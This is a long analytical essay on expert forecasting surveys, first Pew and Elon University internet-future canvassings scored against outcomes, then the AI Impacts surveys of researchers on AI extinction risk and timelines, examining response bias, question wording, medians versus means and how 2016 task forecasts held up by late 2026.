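Even with a clear outcome, the 48% could not be given a Brier score, because it is a share of people rather than a probability. Someone who thinks an event 51% likely gives the same answer as someone who is certain of it. If everyone who said yes was barely over 50% and everyone who said no was at 0%, the average probability would be about 0.48 × 50% = 24%. If everyone who said yes was certain and everyone who said no was just under 50%, it would be about 48% + 0.52 × 50% = 74%. The published split is consistent with any average in between.

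In 2018 the organisers asked 979 people to choose between two predictions for 2030. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) reports that 63% chose the first, that AI would most likely enhance human capacities and empower people, so that most people would be better off than today. The other 37% chose the second, that AI would lessen human autonomy so much that most people would not be better off. Neither option fit a respondent who expected AI to leave both autonomy and living standards unchanged.

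The Hill's *Pew study* reported that a majority of AI experts expected a positive impact. Four days after the report appeared, Fortune ran Kelleher's *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse* (2018). That headline overstated the respondents' pessimism, because the 37% chose "not be better off", which includes staying the same. Both outlets also called the respondents AI experts, although Anderson and colleagues describe a mix that included business leaders and activists.

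The written answers are more informative than the split. Amy Webb, who runs a forecasting firm, wrote in 2014 that she disagreed with the idea that new technology would permanently displace most of the workforce. In 2018 she wrote that AI would eventually leave a large number of people permanently out of work. The two statements are compatible, but the emphasis had changed, and a reader can see why. Some people, like Webb, answer year after year, just as many of the same people contributed to both of Brockman's books.

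### Scoring the predictions of 2004

The oldest round is the best one to check. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports how 1,286 people responded to 14 predictions about 2014. They could agree, disagree or challenge the wording, and between 15% and 20% skipped each item. The table compares seven of the predictions with what had happened ten years later, mostly as recorded in *Predictions Ten Years Later*, a post on the telecommunications consultant's blog POTs and PANs.

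| Prediction for 2014 | Agreed | Disagreed or challenged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one devastating attack on the information network or the US power grid | 66% | 18% | No crippling attack |
| More surveillance through networked devices, and more arrests based on it | 59% | 23% | Much more surveillance; effect on arrests unclear |
| Most students spend part of the school day in virtual classes | 57% | 27% | Not in schools, though common for advanced degrees |
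| A large body of independent creative work circulates freely online and gets wide attention | 54% | 27% | Yes, on YouTube and elsewhere |
| 90% of Americans have much faster broadband at home | 52% | 28% | 83% of homes had broadband, often not much faster |
| More than half of American votes cast online | 32% | 50% | Almost none |
| Most people filter out opposing political views, which deepens polarisation | 32% | 50% | Disputed |

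Leaving out the disputed item, the respondents leaned the right way on surveillance, creative work and online voting, and the wrong way on the other three. Someone who assumed that little would change would have been right on four of the six, namely the attack, the classes, the broadband and the voting. The count is rough, because some verdicts are judgement calls and the other seven predictions are even harder to score, but it gives no sign that the group did better than someone using that simple rule.

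The failed prediction of a devastating attack is the closest to AI risk, since people close to a technology expected it to cause a disaster. It also got the most press. ClickZ's *Experts* announced that a devastating cyber-attack would hit the US within ten years, and Lawrence Journal-World's *Survey* reported experts as saying that one "will strike". Elon University's 2005 press release, *The future of the Internet*, had presented the results as the forecast of nearly 1,300 leading experts and scholars, and used "non-scientific" only near the end.

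One failed prediction does not prove that the respondents were alarmists. If those who agreed thought the attack was 60% likely, they should expect such predictions to fail four times in ten. The survey also did not define "devastating", and some of those who challenged the prediction did so because they expected attacks without deaths or very long outages. Hackers first cut off part of a country's power supply in December 2015, in Ukraine, a year after the deadline and outside the country the prediction covered. By then the series had extended the warning to later years in an October 2014 report, "Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase", which the Imagining the Digital Future Center lists among its publications.

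The sceptics were right about online voting, which was still a distant prospect in 2014. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, wrote that year in Pew Research Center's *Digital Life in 2025* that "we may finally get to Internet voting" if strong authentication became available.

The prediction about political filtering is much harder to judge. POTs and PANs treats the 32% as a plain failure of foresight, because studies had found that people on social networks gather with others who share their outlook. But the prediction was that *most* people would filter out opposing views, and that this would make consensus difficult or impossible. Americans became more polarised, but researchers still disagree about how many of them see only one side online and how much of the polarisation the internet caused.

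Elon University explains that the organisers deliberately bundled claims like this in the 2004 questions to spur discussion. One prediction was that the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks *and* that this would enhance trust in society. Many respondents accepted the first half but rejected the second, and only 39% agreed with the whole prediction. POTs and PANs reads the 39% as the share who thought social networks would be widespread, and concludes that the experts did not foresee Facebook. But a respondent who had foreseen both Facebook and its effect on trust would have had good reason not to agree.

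### The organisers' own look-back

*Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, December 2020) revisits four canvassings, held between 2005 and 2011, that asked about life in 2020. It covers eight trends, which correspond to nine of the 33 scenario questions in those canvassings, but doesn't explain the selection or define a correct prediction. For each trend, it describes what had happened since and reports interviews with one or two people who had answered at the time. It concludes that "many forecasts were on the mark", while others missed much of what shaped the technology.

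Their verdicts on the nine questions don't really support the word "many". They call one prediction indisputably true, that the line between work and personal time would blur, and another somewhat accurate, that English would not displace other languages online. They say three did not come true: a norm against Western technology firms helping authoritarian governments, everyday use of virtual reality, and everyday use of augmented reality. On the other four (intelligence, social tolerance, cheap mobile access everywhere and more responsive institutions), they describe mixed evidence and give no clear verdict, although the evidence on tolerance favors the pessimists.

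The one clear success was also scored generously. The scenario predicted that knowledge workers would have "willingly eliminated" the boundary between work and personal time, and that this would be good for them. Vogels and colleagues count it as true largely because the COVID-19 pandemic had sent Americans home to work. The respondents had not foreseen a pandemic, and few people would say that workers went into lockdown willingly.

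The authors also judge individuals generously. They say that Louis Nauges, a technology strategist, anticipated the implications of mobile connectivity well. In 2005–06 he predicted that by 2020 most mobile networks would provide at least one gigabit per second, anywhere and at any time. The authors don't mention that typical mobile speeds in 2020 were less than a tenth of that.

Even the original percentages can differ between reports. In their look-back, Vogels and colleagues report that 81% of respondents agreed in 2009–10 that the internet would enhance human intelligence by 2020. Pew Research Center's report at the time gave 76% of 895 respondents. Vogels and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it changes no conclusion here.

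None of this makes the look-back dishonest, and parts of it are frank. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued for the optimistic side on intelligence, said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. Christine Boese, who in 2007–08 had expected the internet to favour the extremes over the middle, said things had become worse than she foresaw. Like Edge's essays, these interviews are worth reading for the reasons people give.

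The people who chose the questions also chose, fifteen years later, which ones to revisit and how strictly to read them, already knowing the outcomes. They had an interest in the series looking worthwhile. With 33 questions to choose from and no fixed standard for judging them, another team could have written an equally sincere review and reached a much better or worse result.

A score fixed in advance removes most of that freedom. For example, the organisers could have asked for the probability that more than half of the votes in the November 2014 elections would be cast online, and named the official source that would settle the question. They could then have scored the answers, compared the group with a simple rule on every question, and compared respondents with one another. As POTs and PANs remarks, some of the 1,286 probably guessed very well in 2004, but the results do not show which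 ones.

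## The AI Impacts surveys: what researchers said about extinction

The 5% median for AI researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Unlike the organisers of the Edge collections and the Elon canvassings, she and her colleagues did not pick respondents for their reputation.

AI Impacts does not seem to have published its 2024 results, which it still described as "coming soon" in October 2025, so its newest figures on risk date from October 2023. Opinion may well have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic for humanity's future,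 and 35% chose a slower pace while 38% chose a faster one. Differences in the wording of the two questions may explain some of the gap.

### How AI Impacts reaches researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2023 survey. The team found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published the year before at any of five major conferences or in one leading journal. About 1,600 of the addresses failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) answered. In 2022 the team had written only to a random half of the people who published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences, and 738 answered.

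The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance, sent several reminders, and offered $50 or an equivalent charitable donation for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. In an earlier pilot with about 2,000 people, the team offered the payment to half of them. That half responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

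Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, to keep the questionnaire short. Any one question therefore has far fewer than 2,778 answers. Of those who saw a typical question, 96% answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey. Some readers have wrongly concluded from the smaller counts that most people skipped the questions about extinction.

### The questions and the answers

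The extinction question had three versions, and each respondent got one. In every version, respondents were asked what probability they put on a particular cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half saw the general version, where the cause was "future AI advances". A quarter saw a version about loss of control, and a quarter saw the general version with a limit of 100 years.

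Almost everyone also answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told respondents to assume that such machines will exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These are the 2023 results for the worst outcome in each case:

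| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "extremely bad" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. On the five-outcome question, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

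The answers are not entirely consistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction that AI advances could cause, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a mean probability 3.2 percentage points higher than those asked the general question. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, and the 2022 results leaned the same way. Naming a specific route to disaster may make the disaster easier to imagine. The difference is modest compared with the spread of the answers, but it shows that researchers were not reporting a settled belief.

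#### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. When the median is 5%, an answer can be at most five points below it but as many as 95 points above it, so high answers can raise the mean more than low answers can lower it.

Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, almost exactly the survey's results for the general question. The two highest answers contribute 120 of the 163 total points. The real answers were similarly lopsided, since at least a quarter of respondents to that question gave 19% or more.

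Whether to quote the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median, 5%, describes a typical researcher. The mean, 16%, is the probability you would end up with if you picked a researcher at random and trusted their answer, so it gives the highest estimates full weight. It is also more sensitive to careless answers, because one person who types 100 instead of 0 raises it as much as ten people who each move from 0% to 10%. Quoting only the median leaves out how many researchers gave far higher numbers, while quoting only the mean makes the typical researcher sound three times as worried as they are.

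### Stable belief or round number?

The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and industry researchers and academics gave the same median. This doesn't show that opinion was settled, because the median can stay the same while many answers change. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, about 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. Most of the middle group presumably answered exactly 5%. The median stays in the middle group's range until either of the other two groups grows to half the sample.

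Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. A stable median is therefore compatible with a real change of opinion. Over the same period, the researchers' forecast for when machines would outdo humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, which might have been expected to make them more worried, or at least to shift the median.

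A 2019 survey by other researchers gives another reason for doubt. Its respondents had published at the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, and they divided their probability among the same five outcomes, but their median for "extremely bad" was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. People give numbers like 2% and 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The answers are therefore good evidence that researchers hold something like that view, but weak evidence that they have a specific figure in mind.

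Later respondents may also have known the earlier result. The paper on the 2016 survey was one of the most discussed of 2017, and the invitations linked to previous rounds. This can't explain the 5% in 2016, but it could help explain why the number persisted. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI language models answered the general question, and warns that their answers probably echo published expert polls, among other things. People who have seen the headlines can also echo earlier polls.

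### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Since 85% of the people emailed did not take part, the results would overstate the field's worry if concerned researchers were more likely to respond. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience answered an adapted version of the general question before the event, with a median between 40% and 60%. The changed wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers and the two years between the surveys explain some of the gap, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI catastrophe are also not typical.

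AI Impacts kept its invitation vague to avoid selection bias, but recipients could still recognise Grace's name or her colleagues' affiliations, and people who work on AI safety probably did respond more often than others. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds by looking at people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which at most meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about these impacts "a great deal".

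This is a good reply to the charge that the 5% came from committed worriers. The sample doesn't look alarmist in other ways either. Of the 671 people asked, 55% said concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

But the check can't detect researchers who find the subject silly. They may have thought about it very little and deleted the email for that reason. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research, such as pressure to slow AI down. With tens of thousands of invitations sent, 12 answers are far too few to show how common that objection is.

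A fairly small bias of this kind would move the median. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If researchers who would give at least 5% were 1.4 times as likely to take the survey as those who would give less, the field would be split about evenly, and any stronger bias would put its median below 5%. The finding that a substantial minority sees a serious danger is much less sensitive to this bias. Even if researchers who would give at least 10% were three times as likely to take part, they would still make up about 17% of the field, compared with 38% of respondents.

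Grace and colleagues looked for bias by comparing random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not, using public information about their careers. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. So response rates did vary between groups by more than the factor of 1.4 above, although these particular gaps seem to have done little harm:

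- Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions.
- Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about one in ten of the people on the list.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and respondents who had taken their first degree there gave a median of 10%, so correcting for this would raise the overall figure slightly.
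- Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, about the same as everyone else. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, 48% did.

A comparison like this can only reveal bias related to a person's job, sex, region or seniority. It can't show whether academics who take the survey think differently from equally senior academics who ignore it.

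#### The larger survey from University College London

Critics most often contrast these results with a survey that is larger but has a much lower response rate. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, partly to find out whether the public debate about extreme promises and threats reflects what researchers think. Responsible AI UK presents the team's results under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

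Grace points out that the survey's response rate was 4%, against 15% for hers, and that the team seems to have discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She adds that the team did not explain how it chose whom to invite and reported no attempt to measure non-response bias. She is comparing a rival survey with her own, but her point about response rates is fair, because a sample missing 96% of those invited could be skewed in either direction.

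The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the London team's respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. Most researchers in AI Impacts' survey also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The London team's evidence on existential risk comes from an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" A researcher who puts extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts found much the same priorities when it asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The open question is better for finding out what is on researchers' minds, but it doesn't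 measure the probability they would give to a disaster they didn't mention.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

Few people have practice with small probabilities. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely might answer 5% when 0.0001% would be closer to what they believe.

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute makes this worry hard to dismiss. The Institute asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, and varied how it asked. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. A change that large would move preventing an AI catastrophe from among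 the world's most urgent tasks to a very low priority.

Grace doubts that this explains her results, for several reasons:

- A person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many researchers gave 10% or 50%. If 5% secretly means something tiny, it is unclear what those answers mean.
- As far as she knows, the effect has appeared in only one experiment, and nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are the more accurate ones.
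- People who have thought more about AI risk have presumably come across other unlikely dangers for comparison, yet they do not give lower numbers.

The point about whole numbers rules out simple rounding, but a respondent could still type 5 because it is the customary way to say "small". The argument from people who have thought more is weaker. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had thought little. But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper also reports a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought more putting over 10% on an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought less. The 71% is probably a mistake, since elsewhere the paper gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome.

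It is also unclear whether the lower numbers reflect what people really believe. A list of rare accidents encourages people to put AI among them, just as a box for percentages encourages them to pick a number from 1 to 100. The safest reading of the experiment is that many of the college graduates had no probability in mind until the question gave them a scale. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody seems to have tested this. AI Impacts could easily do so by giving half the respondents in its next survey the "1 in X" version.

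### Extinction, or something like it

Grace concedes more to the objection that the questions mix different outcomes. Extinction means everyone is dead, but "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could cover a world in which people live comfortably while machines make all the important decisions, or one in which they live as captives. Two researchers who both say 10% may be thinking of very different futures.

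AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include any outcome that would amount to the end of humanity's control over its future. As a result, the answers don't show how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. Grace thinks there is some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster and the AI researchers she hears from tend to worry more about other things.

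News coverage tends to drop the distinction. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) left disempowerment out of its headline. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics object to the framing and argue that attention to speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. The survey did ask about such harms, and half of the respondents rated them before any question had mentioned extinction. But researchers who would never have raised extinction unprompted still had to give a probability for it, which was then reported without the rest of the questionnaire.

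Grace thinks the figures are mainly useful for refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The survey refutes it convincingly, because no plausible amount of bias would reduce the worried group to a small fringe. She also writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and nobody can yet check the ones about risk. One version of the extinction question covers the period up to 2123, and the others have no deadline. The earliest deadline on any risk-related question is 2028, and 61% of respondents thought it unlikely that users would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices by then.

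## The AI Impacts surveys: how the researchers' dates turned out

The researchers also gave dates for dozens of things AI might learn to do, and many of those dates have passed. The best-known dates, for when machines will outdo people at everything, are still in the future. We can't yet check those against what happened, but the researchers' answers disagree with one another.

### One question, several answers

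*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. Grace's team asked most of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked a smaller group the same question about every occupation. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 for tasks and by 2138 for occupations.

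An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. It was 77 years later, and the gap has persisted:

| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

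What people read and answered before each question may explain part of the gap. Only those who got the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the occupations question had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably name a later date. Confusing wording is a less likely explanation, since AI Impacts had test respondents say aloud what they thought the questions meant.

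The researchers also answered differently depending on whether they had to give a year or a probability. Half of them named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 survey and includes the raw answers. Among those who named years, the median 50% date for every task was 20 years away. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was 30% for 20 years ahead and reached 50% at 40 years.

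These are two ways of asking for the same belief, and nobody knows which gives better forecasts, so the team averages the results. In 2023 it also asked researchers how much of the way to human level their own area had come since they started working in it, and extrapolated from their answers. That method gave 19 years, compared with 24 when researchers were asked about every task and 93 when they were asked about every occupation. Grace and colleagues concede that if small changes in a question move the answers this much, even the group's combined answer is not an accurate guide.

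### The jump between 2022 and 2023

The researchers' forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, during which ChatGPT came out. Their date for AI being able to do every occupation moved 48 years earlier in those 14 months.

Neither the question wording nor the wider invitation list caused the jump to earlier dates in 2023. Respondents from the two conferences the team had used before gave much the same answers as everyone else. Even with the wording that produced the later date, respondents in 2023 put human-level machines 34 years away, sooner than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

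The dates for narrower tasks moved much less. Researchers gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys and later dates for the other 11, for an average change of one year. A task that is five years away can't move 13 years closer, so some difference is natural. Still, it is odd that the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by a third while the dates for the nearest tasks stayed roughly the same.

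The 13-year shift in 14 months suggests that ChatGPT and its rivals surprised many people in the field that produced them, since forecasters who already understood the pace of progress would not have needed so large a revision. The median date for general AI on the public forecasting site Metaculus also moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

### How to get one date from thousands of answers

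Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace's team fits a smooth curve through or near those points to get that person's probability for any year. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

Adamczewski changed several of these steps. He used curves that pass exactly through all three points, and he took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He also merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving the two questions equal weight. His main estimate is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

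Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from merging the two questions. Adamczewski notes that his other changes barely affect the median year for either question on its own. The choice between mean and median matters more for the early and late parts of the curve. A few people give high probabilities for the early years, which raises the mean, and a minority still gives probabilities near zero for the late years, which lowers it. For occupations, the mean does not reach 80% until 2843.

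He also considered converting the probabilities to odds and taking their geometric mean. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%, so it better reflects the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. But many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can make the average 0% or 100%. He used the median instead, though he rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

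The case for merging is stronger. Of seven academic articles he found that quoted either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, likewise presents 2047 as the survey's finding and discusses "full automation" under the limitations. A reader who sees only 2047 doesn't learn that the same pool of researchers gave 2116 for full automation.

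Yet the merged date of 2073 averages two contradictory answers, and few respondents may believe it. For 2048, the middle half of the individual probabilities runs from 1% to 60%. For occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, near 0% and near 100%. A merged date is a fairer summary of what researchers said, but it could easily be a worse forecast, because it gives 2047 and 2116 the same weight even though progress since 2023 has made 2116 look much less plausible.

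### Two gradings of the 2016 forecasts

The 32 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey make it possible to test the researchers' forecasts, as Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities did in February 2023. Levermore (2023) used only the answers from people who had named years, because the earliest date in the other version of the question was still three years away. The survey team had defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, so he allowed a year for the work and looked at which tasks the researchers had expected to become feasible within 5.5 years of the survey.

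For folding laundry, the median answers were a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 5.5 years and 90% within 10 years. Levermore scored each task using the highest probability whose date had passed, which was 50% for laundry, or 10% if none of its dates had passed. He then judged whether anyone had publicly done the task. No robot had folded laundry as well as a shop employee, so the forecast received a Brier score of 0.25.

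He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, though he thought the number could be from 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if every date had been one and a half times as far away (about 0.27) or one and a half times as close (0.29). He concluded that the researchers had done a fairly good job.

The researchers were about right on the overall pace. Their Brier score of 0.21 was only slightly better than the 0.215 that someone would have scored by giving every task a 30% chance. That forecast would have required knowing roughly how many tasks AI would achieve, but nothing about which ones. The researchers did know a little about which ones. Of the eight tasks to which Levermore's method gave at least 50%, half had been achieved, compared with a quarter of the other 24.

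His method has some rough edges, most of which he points out himself:

- Rounding down to 10%, 50% or 90% makes the forecasts look more cautious than they were. Six tasks that he entered at 10% had happened, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty.
- A small change in a date can move a task from 50% to 10%, so the comparison with earlier and later dates is jumpy.
- He could only count what labs had made public, while the question was about what they could have done.
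- Some verdicts were judgement calls, such as his decision that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex blog, graded the same list a few months later in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted the essay as done. He compared the year each task happened with the year by which the researchers had given it a 50% chance. He reported that six tasks had come sooner than expected and six later, so the panel had leaned neither way. His table shows six early tasks but eight late ones, or nine with translation, unless misses of a year or less are ignored.

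Alexander was most impressed by the forecast for the essay, which the researchers had dated to 2023, the year he thought AI managed it. He credited "this panel of 352 experts", but only 42 people answered the question about essays, and presumably about half of those named a year. When Grace and her colleagues pooled both versions of the question, the 50% date was 9.6 years away, at the start of 2026, so the match with 2023 depends on counting only one version.

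### Platt's law

AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, and the new panel did far worse. Alexander counted nine tasks that arrived earlier than the panel expected and none that arrived later. The panel had given each of eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time it did.

AI had reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, and three judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The panel expected that milestone in 2027. It also expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python programs in 2025, but the judges dated both to 2021. The judges found that ChatGPT reached another five milestones three months after the survey closed, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years.

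Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about thirty years ahead. Pinker's joke in the Edge collection made the same complaint. Alexander thinks that people without a worked-out view choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. They might answer "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 to mean "hard, but people are getting somewhere". How accurate a panel looks when it always answers six years therefore depends on whether it was surveyed six years before the event or only a few months before.

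Comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys can test whether researchers had a fixed date in mind or a fixed number of years from the present. Their forecasts would have moved six years later if they had a fixed number of years in mind, and not at all if they had a fixed date. The predicted date for the median task moved three years later, and Alexander concluded that the researchers were halfway between the two.

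That probably overstates the case for Platt's law. A forecaster who said in 2016 that robots would fold laundry by 2021 had to name a later date in 2022, because robots still couldn't do it. Nine of the 32 tasks had 2016 dates that had arrived by 2022. Among the other 23, the median date moved only one year later. Many of these went from ten years away in 2016 to five years away in 2022. That is close to what someone with a real date in mind would say, but ten and five are also numbers people often give when they are guessing.

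The errors about tasks that AI had already done are harder to excuse. Some respondents may have read the milestones strictly, since Pluribus never entered a World Series tournament, with its thousands of players and rising stakes. Others may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved. But the ChatGPT tasks were straightforward, and the answers about them were no better. Most respondents were probably experts in a narrow part of the field who had never thought about poker or essays before the survey.

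Researchers' backgrounds also seem to affect their forecasts. In 2016, those who had taken their first degree in Asia said machines that could do every task were 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America said 74 years. The team found no such link with how often researchers were cited or how long they had worked in the field.

### The same forecasts in December 2026

Both gradings date from 2023, and several of the grades no longer hold. The table below regrades eleven of the 2016 forecasts. For each, the first date comes from respondents who named a year, and the second combines answers to both versions of the question.

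| Task | Named a year | Both versions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2059 | About 2026 |
| Match the best in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Write a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2027 | About now |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 2026 | 2027 | About now |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2024 | About 2022 |
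| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2025 | About 2025 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2024 | 2023 or 2024 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2022 | Apparently not yet |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | No known win |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 2026 | 2028 | 2026 |

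#### Mathematics

The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The typical score on the Putnam, a competition for university students in the US and Canada, is often close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90. The 2016 panel had not expected such a result until about 2050.

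Research mathematics followed within a year. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026 with a collection of manuscripts. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's October post "The Mathocalypse", OpenAI's results that day included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. The conjecture had been open since 2002, and a proof would be publishable in any journal.

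The 2016 milestone was stricter than that, because machines had to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also think of the theorems themselves, whereas a person posed the Unique Games Conjecture. A strict grader could wait a little longer before counting it as met. But the question was whether a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried, and very few people would now say this is decades away. The forecast was about 35 to 40 years too late.

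Later panels did better, though not steadily. The 2022 panel predicted 2027 for the Putnam, which was close, and 2037 for theorems. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI solved such a problem three years after the survey.

#### Language and sound

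The 2016 panel predicted the language and sound milestones well, and its errors were usually a few years. General-purpose language models were translating major languages at least as well as a fluent amateur by 2023 or 2024. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US history exam, a test for American high-school students that includes essays. The essay milestone also required passing plagiarism detectors, which check for copied text and usually find none in a newly generated essay.

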